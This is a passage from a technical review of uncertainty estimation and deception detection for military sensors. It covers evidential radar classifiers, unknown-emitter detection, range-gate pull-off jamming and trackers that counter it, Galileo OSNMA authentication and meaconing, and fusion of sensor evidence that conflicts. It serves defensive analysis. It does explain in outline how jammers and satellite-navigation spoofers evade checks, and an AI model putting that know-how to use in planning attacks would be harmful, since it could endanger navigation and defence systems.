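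where *a* is a learned number between 0 and 1 and φ falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance grows. In the simplest case, the support s goes to the prototype's own class and the rest, 1 − s, stays on the complete list of classes, written Ω. If *a* is 0.9, a signal exactly on the prototype leaves 0.1 on Ω. A signal so far away that φ is 0.01 leaves 0.991. Dempster's rule then combines the prototypes. Two that each give 0.5 to the same class leave 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, on Ω.

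Strictly, belief on Ω means that the signal came from one of the listed classes but the evidence does not show which, because the theory assumes that the list is complete. In practice, a signal far from the training data leaves most of its belief on Ω whether or not its class is listed, so engineers can use high belief on Ω as a warning of an unlisted emitter.

ELC's final uncertainty score is not simply the belief left on Ω. The system computes how useful each possible answer is expected to be, using a setting for pessimism that Rabie and colleagues fix at 0.9. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, their formulas reduce to

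uncertainty = 1 − maxₖ [ mₖ + 0.1 · m(Ω) ]

where mₖ is the belief in class *k* and m(Ω) is the belief left unassigned. A signal with half its belief on radar A and half on radar B gets an uncertainty of 0.5. A signal with half on A and half on Ω gets 0.45. Rabie and colleagues describe the score as epistemic, but it reacts to a conflict between two known radars about as strongly as to missing knowledge.

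### Selective prediction and its cost

A measure of doubt is useful only if the system acts on it. In selective prediction, the system answers when its uncertainty u(x) is at or below a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers. Rabie and colleagues define selective recall as the share of those answers that are right:

selective recall = (right answers with u(x) ≤ τ) / (all answers with u(x) ≤ τ)

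Lowering the threshold usually raises this share and reduces coverage.

The study used five datasets. Two contain synthetic radar pulses, with five kinds of pulse in RadNIST and five kinds of modulation in RadChar. The other three contain recordings of individual transmitters: drone controllers, low-power LoRa radios, and software radios of the same model that sent identical packets. The classifier was trained on the datasets in stages. After each stage, the training procedure removed the less useful weights and froze the rest, so that later stages could reuse the frozen weights but not change them. Networks often lose old knowledge as they continue to learn, and freezing the weights prevents this.

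Rabie and colleagues compared ELC with a Bayesian version and a plain one, all trained in stages. The table shows the average share of signals that each version labelled correctly, before any abstention.

| Data | ELC | Bayesian version | Plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both radar sets | 90.8% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Drone controllers | 99.0% | 96.4% | 97.9% |
| LoRa radios | 96.0% | 91.2% | 90.6% |
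| Identical software radios | 76.9% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| All three transmitter sets | 92.0% | 71.3% | 90.9% |

ELC's largest lead over the Bayesian version, 20.7 points on the combined transmitter sets, mostly reflects the Bayesian version's poor result, since ELC beat the plain version there by only 1.1 points. The test was also easier than field use would be, because the classifier did not have to work out which group a signal belonged to. The network switches on a separate set of weights for each group of signals, and the study scores each group separately.

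Rabie and colleagues tested selective prediction only on the two radar sets. On RadChar at −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the signal's power, abstaining raised ELC's recall by up to 46% (apparently percentage points). The Bayesian version gained 5 to 10% at low signal-to-noise ratios. On RadNIST, the best gains were 17% for ELC and 15% for the Bayesian version.

These gains came at an overall coverage of 80%, meaning the system left one pulse in five unlabelled. Across all noise levels, ELC's recall on RadChar was 86.4% without abstention and 95.0% with it. If both figures describe the same pulses, then out of every 100, ELC labels about 86 correctly and 14 wrongly without abstention, and about 76 correctly and 4 wrongly with it. Abstention therefore loses about 10 correct labels to avoid about 10 errors. By the same calculation, on RadNIST, where recall rose from 95.2% to 99.7%,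 it loses about 15 correct labels to avoid about 5 errors. Whether abstention is worthwhile in either case depends on how much worse a wrong label is than no label.

The coverage at −20 decibels was probably much lower than 80%. Rabie and colleagues set one threshold for each dataset and let the share of rejected pulses vary with the noise, but they do not report that share for −20 decibels. If each of the 20 noise levels tested had the same number of pulses, the threshold could reject nearly every pulse at the four noisiest levels and still leave about 80% coverage overall. The gain of 46% may therefore be based on few answers.

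Rabie and colleagues also checked how well the uncertainty score separates right answers from wrong ones at −10 decibels and below. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is no better than guessing. ELC beat the Bayesian version by 12 points on RadChar, but the two were within a point of each other on RadNIST, so ELC's clear advantage comes from one synthetic dataset. Every pulse in these tests belonged to a class that the network had learned, so the tests show that ELC can detect trouble caused by noise, but not how it would treat a new type of radar.

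### Do evidential methods measure ignorance?

Epistemic uncertainty should shrink as a model learns more. With three radars and the formula u = K/S, 27 units of evidence give "unknown" a value of 0.1, and 2,997 units reduce it to 0.001. But this evidence is a number the network learns to output, not a count of its recordings, and the training loss affects how large it becomes.

Shen and Wornell (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, build on earlier findings that the epistemic uncertainty learned by evidential deep learning methods does not vanish even with infinite data. They argue that the methods are better understood as energy-based detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and that when they work well, they do so despite measuring uncertainty poorly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented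 by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, find problems in training such models and conclude that their epistemic uncertainty is only relative. A higher value may mean more ignorance than a lower one, but it does not measure how much the model has yet to learn.

Training has trouble determining how much a model should doubt its own probabilities. Suppose a certain measurement comes from radar A 70% of the time. One model gives A a probability of exactly 70%. Another treats the true probability as uncertain, somewhere between 50% and 90%, with an average of 70%. Both predict the next signal's label equally well. A single label per signal isn't enough to determine which model has the right amount of doubt, so the amount a model learns depends heavily on the loss function the engineers chose.

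*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (Pandey, Choi and Yu, 2025) offers a partial reply. It points out that the designers of evidential models intended uncertainty to be high both far from the training data and at the boundaries between classes, because this helps to prevent confident errors. This is a good defence of the score as a warning, but it does not answer the objection that the score fails to measure ignorance. At a boundary between two well-recorded radars, more data may not remove the uncertainty, in which case it is aleatoric however the model labels it.

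Pandey and colleagues also found that when an evidential model produces no evidence for a training example, the example has no effect on the model's weights. A network could therefore learn nothing from a labelled recording of a new radar mode if the mode is unfamiliar enough. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, one evidential model reached about 36% accuracy, nearly 40 percentage points below an ordinary softmax model. Pandey and colleagues add a term to the loss so that the model can learn from such examples.

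ELC uses prototypes and a different loss, so these criticisms may not all apply to it. Its results are still what we would expect from Shen and Wornell's account, because a score can be good at picking out errors without measuring the classifier's ignorance. An electronic-warfare system can use such a score to decide which answers to hold back, but the score is weak grounds for deciding whether a doubtful pulse needs a longer recording or a new library entry.

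### Recognising a new transmitter

An out-of-distribution input is a type of input that was not in the training data. To test whether a detector can find such inputs, researchers train a classifier on signals from some transmitters, hold out another transmitter, and check whether the held-out transmitter's signals score higher than those from the known transmitters.

Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, of the defence company RTX's research centre, did this with POWDER, a public set of recordings that a fixed receiver made of four 4G base stations in Salt Lake City on two days. They trained a network on three stations, treating each station on each day as a separate class, and used the fourth station as the unknown.

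Their detectors adjust the network's internal features before computing the energy score. The simplest, ReAct, caps each feature at a fixed limit, because earlier work had found that unfamiliar inputs produce unusual spikes. VRA also sets low values to zero, and PLF uses a more flexible curve with seven adjustable parameters. Tuning these settings normally requires examples of the unknown signals. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi avoided this by holding back two of the six known classes at a time, training a network on the other four, and choosing settings that distinguished the missing classes from those four.

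The table shows the resulting AUROC, which here is the chance that a random signal from the unknown station scores higher than a random signal from a known one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Detector | Unknown station, day 1 | Unknown station, day 2 | Both days pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 0.931 | 0.497 | 0.858 |
| VRA | 0.950 | 0.696 | 0.907 |
| PLF | 0.932 | 0.758 | 0.902 |

The good pooled results mostly reflect the first day, which supplied about 51,800 signals from each station, compared with about 10,400 on the second. If both days counted equally, VRA's result would fall from 0.907 to about 0.82 and ReAct's from 0.858 to about 0.71. The unknown station was the same on both days, so a system relying on these detectors could recognise it as new one day and often miss it the next. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi suggest that the station's signals resembled those of the known stations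 more closely on the second day.

Tuning on real examples of the unknown station could make detection worse. PLF's AUROC was only 0.450 when it was tuned on the station's signals from day 2 and tested on day 1, compared with 0.932 when it was tuned on the held-back classes. The detector had probably overfitted to one kind of unfamiliar signal. The better result with held-back classes is encouraging for electronic warfare, where nobody can collect examples of a mode the opponent has never used, though a single unknown station is weak evidence.

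The stations also stood in different places, so the unknown station may have stood out partly because of the path its signals took to the receiver, not its hardware. A detector that had learned the path might raise an alarm when a known transmitter moved. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi want the system to flag changes in known transmitters too, including new frequency modes, because the classifier may be unreliable on them. An alarm then shows that a signal differs from the training data, but not whether it comes from a new radar or a known one in a new mode.

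Krasnov, Milosheski and colleagues (2025), in *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors*, show how much depends on what the transmitters send. They describe a received signal roughly as

x(t) ≈ message(t) + fingerprint(t)

where the hardware fingerprint is much weaker than the message. Their detectors learned from unlabelled signals, grouped similar ones and flagged any signal unusually far from the nearest group.

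When six Wi-Fi devices all sent the same message, the signals differed mostly because of their transmitters, and the best detector reached an AUROC of 99.3%. With 16 transmitters that sent different messages, no detector working on the raw signal did better than 51.3%, close to guessing. The message varied far more between signals than the transmitter's fingerprint did, so the networks grouped signals by message.

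Krasnov and colleagues recovered part of the loss by ignoring the order of the measurements. They counted how many of each signal's values fell into each cell of a 60-by-60 grid. Random messages look much alike in the resulting pictures, so the fingerprint has more influence. The best result rose to 71.5%, though several other designs stayed near 50% on the same pictures. The 71.5% may be optimistic, because they picked the best point in training by checking performance on the test data. The two datasets also differ in their devices and in the number of unknowns, so the message may not explain the whole gap.

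A radar that repeats one waveform resembles the easy case, while a radio carrying conversation resembles the hard one. A radar that changes its waveform from pulse to pulse may be closer to the hard case. High scores from tests with identical messages, such as the packets in Rabie and colleagues' software-radio data, are therefore a poor guide to performance on ordinary radio traffic.

An unfamiliar signal can also be what the system is looking for. Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs*, trained a network only on radar echoes from the sea and treated small targets as out-of-distribution inputs. The network compresses an echo z and rebuilds it as ẑ, and the system raises an alarm when the error ‖z − ẑ‖² is large. In simulations and on real recordings of the sea, this found more targets than standard detectors did at the same rate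 of false alarms. When Mondal and Sundaramoorthi tried a similar rebuilding method on the base stations, its AUROC was 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. The stations' signals differed from one another much less than a target's echo differs from the sea's. They were all the same type of 4G signal, so a network that could rebuild the known stations' signals could probably rebuild the unknown one's as well.

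### Familiar signals that are false

Of these studies, only Yang and Sahay's includes a simulated attack. They added computed disturbances to the test signals,

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L)

where ε limits the size of the disturbance and ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which each sample should change to increase the classifier's loss L. With a disturbance about three times as powerful as the noise, the ensemble remained more accurate than the single network. Yang and Sahay call the altered signals out-of-distribution samples and take the result as a sign of better uncertainty estimates. But they measured how often the ensemble was still right, not whether its uncertainty rose when it was wrong. The result suggests that this attack fools an ensemble less easily, and leaves open whether an ensemble would notice that something had fooled it. Their formula also uses the loss of one member network, so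 an opponent who knew about all 15 might do more damage.

A warship could transmit a close copy of a fishing boat's navigation radar signal. If the real radar produces the scores (10, 7, 6), the copy might produce (9.8, 6.9, 5.9). The copy's energy would be −9.87 instead of −10.07, and softmax would give the boat's radar 93.0% instead of 93.6%, so a threshold that accepts the real radar would almost certainly accept the copy. The copy would also lie close to the boat's prototypes, leaving little belief on "unknown", and the networks in an ensemble would probably agree. These methods would correctly detect a resemblance to the boat's radar, but none of them checks whether a boat is present.

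Hardware fingerprints, which may be hard to copy, are the most promising exception. Krasnov and colleagues say an unknown-emitter detector should find spoofed sources. But their data and the POWDER recordings include only transmitters sending their own ordinary signals, so neither study tested a transmitter built to imitate another.

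## How can one sensor test whether a signal is real?

A radar tracking an aircraft can compare each new echo with the aircraft's earlier movements. The energy score and the ensemble measure only how closely a signal resembles the training data. A single sensor can also check whether a signal is physically possible, check whether an echo matches a change the sensor just made to its pulse, or verify the signal with a cryptographic key.

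### Testing the innovation

A tracking filter is software that estimates where a target is and how it is moving. The most common kind, the Kalman filter, carries its last estimate forward by one time step, forecasts the next measurement ẑ, and waits for the actual measurement z. The difference is the innovation:

ν = z − ẑ

The filter then moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement and repeats the cycle.

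It also computes how large an innovation to expect. If the forecast range has a standard deviation of 18 metres and the measurement one of 24 metres, the expected variance of the innovation is S = 18² + 24² = 900, a standard deviation of 30 metres. Suppose the radar then measures a range 90 metres from the forecast. The squared ratio is

ν²/S = 90²/30² = 9

If the filter's model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, this ratio exceeds 6.63 only 1% of the time, so the measurement fails a test at the 99% limit.

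One failed test is weak evidence that a signal is false. If a radar measures twice a second, a genuine measurement will fail about every 50 seconds. A real aircraft can also cause a failure by manoeuvring. An aircraft that begins a 3 g turn (an acceleration of three times gravity) is about 92 metres from its forecast position after 2.5 seconds, so a system that discarded every surprising measurement could lose a real aircraft as it turned.

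A small, persistent error causes the opposite problem. A bias of 10 metres contributes only 10²/30², or 0.11, to the ratio. With ordinary noise added, about 1.4% of the measurements fail instead of 1%, a difference nobody would notice. Averaging many innovations makes the bias easier to detect. As with repeated range readings, averaging 100 independent innovations cuts the standard error from 30 metres to 3, so a bias of 10 metres is 3.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce an average that far from zero less than once in 1,000 trials. This calculation assumes that the innovations are independent. If some slowly changing error affects ten measurements in a row alike, the 100 innovations are only as informative as about ten independent ones. The standard error is then 9.5 metres, and a bias of 10 metres is too close to it to distinguish from chance.

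The average innovation also fails as a test if the filter adapts to the false measurements. Suppose an aircraft hovers at a fixed distance while a jammer makes it appear to recede at 5 metres a second. The false range grows by 2.5 metres between half-second measurements. A simple filter that estimates only position, and moves a quarter of the way towards each measurement, makes forecasts that lag behind the measurements by 2.5/0.25, or 10 metres. The average innovation reveals that lag. A filter that also estimates velocity raises its velocity estimate until it reaches 5 metres a second. It then forecasts each false range correctly, and the average innovation returns to zero. A fixed offset of 10 metres would disappear from the innovations of either filter, because both would move their position estimates by 10 metres.

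Radars that track aircraft need filters that estimate velocity, so the innovation test can detect a gradual deception only for a short time, before the filter absorbs the error.

### A tracker that expects a false echo

A filter can do better if its model includes the deception. Calatrava, Ranganathan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigation of Radar Range Deception Jamming Using Random Finite Sets*, built such a tracker against "range gate pull-off". In this technique a jammer on the aircraft returns a copy of the radar's pulse on top of the real echo, then delays the copy more and more:

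false range = true range + v · (t − t₀)

where v is the speed at which the false echo draws away and t₀ is the starting time. At the start the two echoes are essentially identical, and Jia, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AWSPNet*, consider it generally impossible for a radar to tell them apart. Once they are further apart than the radar's resolution, the radar receives both.

A random finite set is a collection in which both the number of items and their values are random. The tracker models each scan as the union of three such sets: the aircraft's echo (or nothing, if the radar misses it), the jammer's echoes, and false alarms from terrain or weather. It keeps many hypotheses about which echo belongs to the aircraft and reweights them by Bayes' rule after every scan. Each hypothesis contains the aircraft's position and velocity and the unknown bias b that the jammer adds to the range.

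A single echo cannot determine the bias b. An echo at 10,500 metres fits an aircraft at that distance with no jammer, but it equally fits an aircraft at 10,000 metres with a bias of 500 metres. Two echoes, at 10,000 and 10,500 metres, fit an aircraft at 10,000 metres with a jammer that adds 500 metres. Subtracting the bias from the false echo then gives a second measurement of the aircraft's distance. The same two echoes would also fit an aircraft at 10,500 metres with a bias of −500 metres, so the tracker gives zero weight to any hypothesis with a negative bias.

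Calatrava and colleagues simulated a square kilometre with about 20 false alarms per scan, 100 scans half a second apart, and a 98% chance of detecting each real or false echo. The aircraft flew straight or made three 3 g turns, while false echoes drew away at between 0.5 and 5 metres a second. Over 1,000 runs, their tracker's position error was up to 20 metres smaller than that of a tracker that allowed for false alarms but not for jammers. Their tracker recovered within about five scans of a turn. Without jamming, the additional modelling barely reduced accuracy after the first ten scans.

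A simpler version assumed a fixed bias of 70 metres, with a wide margin, instead of estimating it. It followed the aircraft nearly as well but detected the attack poorly. In one scenario, once the false echo was more than 100 metres from the aircraft, the computed probability of jamming fell quickly to zero while the jamming continued. The track stayed accurate because the false echo was by then too far away to disturb it. A system that used this probability to detect deception would have treated the attack as over.

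The results are optimistic because the simulated jammers behaved as the tracker expected. If an opponent could place the false echo nearer than the aircraft, the rule against negative biases would tend to make the tracker follow the false echo and attribute the real one to the jammer. The method also needs both echoes. If a jammer drowned out the real echo, the tracker would have only one measurement and could not recover the bias from it.

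### Physical consistency

A radar can also check whether an echo stays within the physical limits of the object it seems to come from, such as its maximum acceleration. In the simulated pull-offs that Jia and colleagues used, false targets accelerated at 50 to 200 metres per second squared (roughly 5 to 20 g). A crewed fighter manages about 9 g, so the upper part of that range would reveal the deception, if the radar is right that it is tracking a crewed fighter and not a missile. The opponent can respond by accelerating the false echo more gently, so the limit slows the deception but doesn't prevent it. A false echo takes 2.2 seconds to move 500 metres at 200 metres per second squared, and ten seconds at 10 metres per second squared.

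A second check compares two measurements of speed. A radar can calculate speed from the change in range over time, or from the Doppler shift

f = 2v·f₀/c

where v is the speed towards the radar and f₀ the radar's frequency. At 10 gigahertz, 5 metres a second gives a shift of about 333 hertz. If a device delays its copies without changing their frequency, the range drifts while the Doppler shift stays that of the real aircraft. At a pull-off speed of 5 metres a second, the range after 30 seconds is 150 metres greater than the Doppler shift implies. With a random error of 30 metres in each range, the difference between two ranges has an error of about 42 metres, so the mismatch is 3.5 times the expected error. An opponent can close this gap by shifting the frequency to match, a combined technique that Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025), in *Advances in Anti-Deception Jamming Strategies for Radar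 Systems*, list among the standard ones. The two speeds then agree on a false value.

Signal strength is of limited help in spotting a false echo. An echo's power falls with the fourth power of distance, so an aircraft twice as far away returns a sixteenth as much. But moving a false echo from 20 kilometres to 20.5 should weaken it by only about 9%, and a real echo varies much more than that as the aircraft turns. Strength is more useful at the start of a pull-off, when the jammer often sends a copy stronger than the real echo to capture the radar's tracking circuits. In their survey, Calatrava and colleagues describe this difference in amplitude as particularly informative, but note that a false target need not be stronger than the real one, only strong enough for the radar to detect.

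A signal's direction of arrival exposes a jammer that is somewhere other than the target it is imitating. It is much less useful against a jammer on the target aircraft itself, because the false echoes come from the right direction. Some trackers therefore treat two echoes at different distances but almost exactly the same angle as a probable deception, although two aircraft flying one behind the other could produce the same pattern. The measured direction can also be wrong. In "cross-eye" jamming, two coordinated transmitters distort the arriving wave so that the radar measures the wrong angle.

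All these checks depend on the opponent neglecting some property of the signal. The survey concludes that the checks may be insufficient when real and false echoes have similar features, and that a radar working alone is limited by its single viewpoint. A physical decoy can pass every check because its echo comes from a real object.

### Learned detectors of false echoes

Engineers can also train a network to find differences that nobody has written as rules, such as subtle patterns in the distortions that recording leaves in a copy. Jia and colleagues' network, AWSPNet, works on the raw echo before the radar slides its stored pulse along it, because that step makes false echoes look like real ones. Like ELC, AWSPNet uses prototypes. It has one for the real target and one for each of about ten kinds of jamming, and it assigns a new echo to the nearest prototype.

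All the data came from a simulator. The table shows the share of signals the network labelled correctly at four signal-to-noise ratios, depending on the noise in its training data.

| Trained on signals at | −6 dB | −3 dB | 0 dB | 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB only | 52.4% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
| −6 dB only | 82.4% | 61.9% | 56.0% | 50.1% |
| A mixture | 90.5% | 94.3% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

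In the second row, a network trained only on noisy signals got worse as the signals became cleaner, so it had evidently learned something about the noise as well as the jamming. A change of radar, receiver or terrain could matter as much, and simulated tests of this kind would not show it. The mixture is clearly the best choice, although it scores a few points lower on clean signals.

These accuracies don't show how often the network accepts a false echo as an aircraft, because they count that error the same as mistaking one kind of jamming for another. Suppose there are ten kinds of false echo and one kind of real target, all equally common. A network with an overall accuracy of 90.5% could then accept none of the false echoes as real, or about one in ten.

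Speed is another obstacle. Jia and colleagues report an inference time of about 0.2 seconds on a desktop graphics processor. If that is the time for one recording of the size used in training (128 pulses spaced 5 microseconds apart), processing takes about 300 times as long as the recording itself.

Tests with field recordings are closer to real conditions. *A Model and Data Dual-driven Approach for Multitargets Detection under Mainlobe Jamming* (2025) added synthetic targets to radar clutter (unwanted echoes from the surroundings) recorded in a field experiment. But it measured how well a method finds targets despite jamming, not how well it recognises false ones. Calatrava and colleagues' survey reports that the learned detectors it covers often need large amounts of training data and tend to overfit to one simulated environment.

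An opponent can also alter false echoes to mislead the network. According to *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026), crude alterations spoil the false echo's match with the radar's pulse, which weakens the false target, and raise the background noise enough to trigger alarms. A learned detector is therefore safer alongside the radar's ordinary processing than in place of it, because an altered echo has to get past both. However, an alteration designed to preserve the match could still get past both.

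### Unpredictable pulses

Besides examining what it receives, the radar can vary what it transmits. If each pulse differs from the last in a way that the opponent cannot predict, the radar can tell an echo of the current pulse from a copy of an earlier one, because only the echo will carry the change.

One method gives each pulse a random phase θₙ, the point in its cycle at which the wave starts. The radar removes that phase from the corresponding echo and adds up N echoes. Real echoes all line up, so their sum has N times the amplitude of one echo and N² times the power. If a jammer's copies lag by one pulse, each still has a leftover phase of θₙ₋₁ − θₙ, which is random:

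false sum = Σₙ exp(i(θₙ₋₁ − θₙ))

The power of this sum is only N on average, so with 64 pulses the real echo gains a factor of 64, or 18 decibels, over a false echo that started with the same strength. But the false echo's energy spreads across other Doppler frequencies, where it can hide weak targets.

How well random pulse changes work against a false echo depends on the echo's delay. A false echo that appears nearer than the jammer has to leave the jammer before the radar's pulse reaches it, so the opponent must predict the pulse. Random changes make that very difficult, which is why Calatrava and colleagues left nearer false echoes out of their tracking study. A false echo that appears further away can be a copy of the current pulse, sent a moment after it arrives. Accordingly, the survey reports that pulse changes defeat jammers that repeat earlier pulses, but that pull-off remains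 effective against radars that vary their frequency or pulse timing. Some jammers record a slice of the pulse and send it back before the whole pulse has arrived. Coding that changes within the pulse makes such slices harder to reassemble.

These methods also somewhat reduce the radar's performance. Random pulses produce higher sidelobes, which are faint false echoes around each real one that can hide smaller real echoes. Newer processing suppresses the sidelobes but requires much more computation. Orderly codes need less computation, but an opponent can learn their pattern. A receiver that only listens cannot use these methods because it sends no pulses.

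A matching echo shows that something has just received the current pulse and returned it. A corner reflector or a sufficiently fast recorder can do this too.

### Authentication of navigation signals

A navigation receiver cannot query a satellite, but the satellite can include evidence of its identity in the signal. Galileo, the European Union's satellite-navigation system, does this for its navigation messages through a service called OSNMA, which attaches a short code, or tag, to the data describing each satellite's orbit and clock. EUSPA, the EU's space agency, declared the service operational in July 2025, according to its *From Testing to Operations* (2025).

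Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GalSAS-SDR-SIM*, set out how it works. In simplified form,

tag = truncate(F(K, m))

where m is the message together with its time and satellite number, K is a secret key, and F is a function whose result nobody can compute without the key. The satellites broadcast the message and the tag first and release the key later. The receiver stores the message, checks that the released key belongs to an authentic chain of keys, computes the tag itself and compares the two. A forger who changes the message cannot produce the right tag in time, because the key is still secret. Users need no secret keys of their own, which would be hard to protect in millions of devices.

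The method assumes that the receiver roughly knows the time. Once a key is public, anyone can use it to make a valid tag, so a receiver whose clock is far enough behind may accept a message forged after the key's release. A receiver that gets its time only from the satellites is relying on the signals it is trying to verify. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) examines attacks that exploit the method's dependence on the receiver's clock.

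OSNMA also leaves the most important measurement, each signal's travel time, unprotected. A receiver uses these times to calculate its position, but the tag covers only the message. An opponent can therefore change a signal's timing while keeping the authentic message. Each microsecond of delay adds 300 metres to the measured range, and the tag remains valid. EUSPA's *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide* states that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing but makes it significantly harder. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it.

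The Signal Authentication Service, now in testing, is meant to authenticate the timing. On a second frequency, Galileo encrypts the rapid code that receivers use to measure range. The receiver downloads short pieces of this code in advance, in a form it cannot yet read, and records the satellite signal when those pieces are due. When OSNMA releases the key, the receiver decrypts each piece and slides it along the recording to look for a match. A strong match at the expected delay confirms that the signal used for ranging contained the secret code, which a forger could not have generated beforehand.

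The receiver can confirm a signal only after receiving it, and it checks only short pieces. In Wang and colleagues' simulator, the pieces last 4 to 16 milliseconds and recur every 100 to 1,000 milliseconds, so the receiver directly checks between 0.4% and 16% of the signal. Longer or more frequent pieces make a forgery easier to detect but need more storage and computation. Placing the pieces at random makes the checks harder to predict.

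On 16 September 2026, five Galileo satellites broadcast the encrypted signal for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* reports that the signal gave positions to receivers in the Netherlands and at Jammertest, an annual Norwegian trial in which the authorities jam and spoof navigation signals. Five satellites are only one more than the minimum for a position, so this was a demonstration. EUSPA plans to validate and accredit the system in 2027, before it is declared operational.

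Even the two services together promise protection against "a wide range" of spoofing attacks, in ESA's words, and not against all. In an attack called meaconing, which ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* describes, an opponent captures real satellite signals and rebroadcasts them elsewhere. If he relays the whole band immediately, every message and every secret code is genuine. Suppose his antenna is at x_r and the relayed signals travel a further distance d to the victim. Ignoring delays in his equipment, the victim measures

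ρᵢ = |x_r − sᵢ| + d + c·b

for each satellite *i* at position sᵢ, where b is the victim's clock error. The extra distance is the same for every satellite, so the receiver attributes it to its clock and calculates the position of the opponent's antenna. If d is 3 kilometres, the apparent clock error jumps by 10 microseconds when the relay takes over. A receiver with a stable clock could detect that jump, provided it had the right time beforehand.

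## How should a system weigh sources that contradict each other?

A relayed satellite signal can pass every test that a navigation receiver runs by itself, but it does not affect the accelerometers and gyroscopes aboard the same aircraft. If the receiver's position jumps 3 kilometres and the motion sensors measured no such movement, at least one source is wrong. The comparison helps because the two sources fail for different reasons. However, motion sensors drift, so many aircraft correct them with satellite positions, and an opponent who shifts the false position slowly enough can shift the corrected estimate with it.

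### Shared causes of failure

Suppose an opponent can fool each of three sensors 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three are fooled at once in 0.1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the same trick works on all of them, they can be fooled at once in up to 10% of cases.

Even a small shared cause of failure removes most of the benefit of using several sensors. If one trick fools all three sensors 1% of the time, and unrelated causes make up the rest of each sensor's 10% failure rate, all three fail together about 1.1% of the time, nearly eleven times the 0.1% rate for independent sensors. Adding seven more sensors with the same weakness would not bring the rate below 1%.

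A corner reflector can fool two radars of different makes because both rely on a strong echo. An infrared camera detects heat, which the reflector does not produce, though cloud may block its view. Sensors that work on different principles can still fail for the same reason later in processing, for example if both use the same false satellite position to place a target on the map, or if their classifiers learned from the same mislabelled recordings.

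### Bayesian fusion

Bayes' rule extends to two sensors by multiplying the probabilities of their measurements:

P(k | x₁, x₂) ∝ P(k) · P(x₁ | k) · P(x₂ | k)

The sign ∝ means that the system then divides each product by the sum over all *k*, so that the probabilities add up to one. The multiplication is valid only if the two sensors' errors are independent for an object of a given type.

When there are only two possible answers, the calculation is easier in odds. Suppose sensor A's reading is ten times as likely to come from an aircraft as from a decoy, while sensor B's is five times as likely to come from a decoy. If aircraft and decoys were equally common beforehand, the odds are 10 to 5, or 2 to 1, in favour of an aircraft, a probability of 67%. If decoys were four times as common, the probability falls to 33%. The starting odds are hard to set because an opponent chooses how many decoys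 to use.

The final 67% does not show that the sensors disagreed. Two weak readings that both slightly favour an aircraft could give the same number.

### Dempster's rule

Dempster–Shafer theory, which some evidential classifiers use inside a single network, can also combine separate sensors and keep a record of their disagreement. As in those classifiers, each source may leave part of its belief on Ω, or "unknown". Dempster's rule combines two sources as follows:

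m(X) = Σ m₁(Y) · m₂(Z) / (1 − K)

The sum runs over every pair of answers Y and Z whose overlap is X. K, the conflict, is the total of the products for pairs that don't overlap.

Let source A put 0.9 on "aircraft" and B put 0.8 on "decoy", with the rest on "unknown". There are four products:

| | B: decoy (0.8) | B: unknown (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| A: aircraft (0.9) | conflict, 0.72 | aircraft, 0.18 |
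| A: unknown (0.1) | decoy, 0.08 | unknown, 0.02 |

The rule discards the conflict of 0.72 and divides the other products by the remaining 0.28. The result is 0.64 for aircraft, 0.29 for decoy and 0.07 for unknown.

The two sources were almost equally confident, yet "aircraft" ends up with more than twice the belief of "decoy". This is because B left 0.2 of its belief on "unknown", which is compatible with A's answer, while A left only 0.1. The rule therefore favours the source that reports less uncertainty, so a badly calibrated classifier that reports high confidence about everything gets too much influence. *Target Type Tracking with PCR5 and Dempster's rules* describes the rule as suited to independent and equally reliable sources. If an opponent has found a way to fool one source, the two are no longer equally reliable.

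### Discounting by reliability

The usual correction is discounting, which *Conservative, Proportional and Optimistic Contextual Discounting in the Belief Functions Theory* (2013) traces to Glenn Shafer, one of the theory's founders. Let β be the degree of belief that a source is reliable. The system multiplies each of the source's beliefs by β and moves the remainder to "unknown":

m′(X) = β · m(X) for every X other than Ω

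m′(Ω) = 1 − β + β · m(Ω)

With β = 0.5, source A's belief in "aircraft" falls from 0.9 to 0.45, and its belief in "unknown" rises to 0.55. The conflict with B falls from 0.72 to 0.36. Dempster's rule now gives 0.14 for aircraft, 0.69 for decoy and 0.17 for unknown.

The conclusion has reversed although neither sensor measured anything new. The two answers tie at β = 0.89, so an error of only about a tenth in A's assumed reliability can decide whether the system reports an aircraft or a decoy.

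A single β may also be too crude. Contextual discounting uses a separate β for each possible answer. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023), which combines several kinds of medical scan, defines βₖ as the belief that a source is reliable if the true answer is *k*. The idea suits electronic warfare because a radar may be very reliable when the object is a real aircraft but unreliable when it is a decoy built to fool radar.

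Discounting treats an unreliable source as an uninformative one. That suits a faulty sensor, but a sensor controlled by an opponent is worse than uninformative. Its errors all favour the answer the opponent wants, so giving it any weight gives the opponent some influence.

### Zadeh's objection

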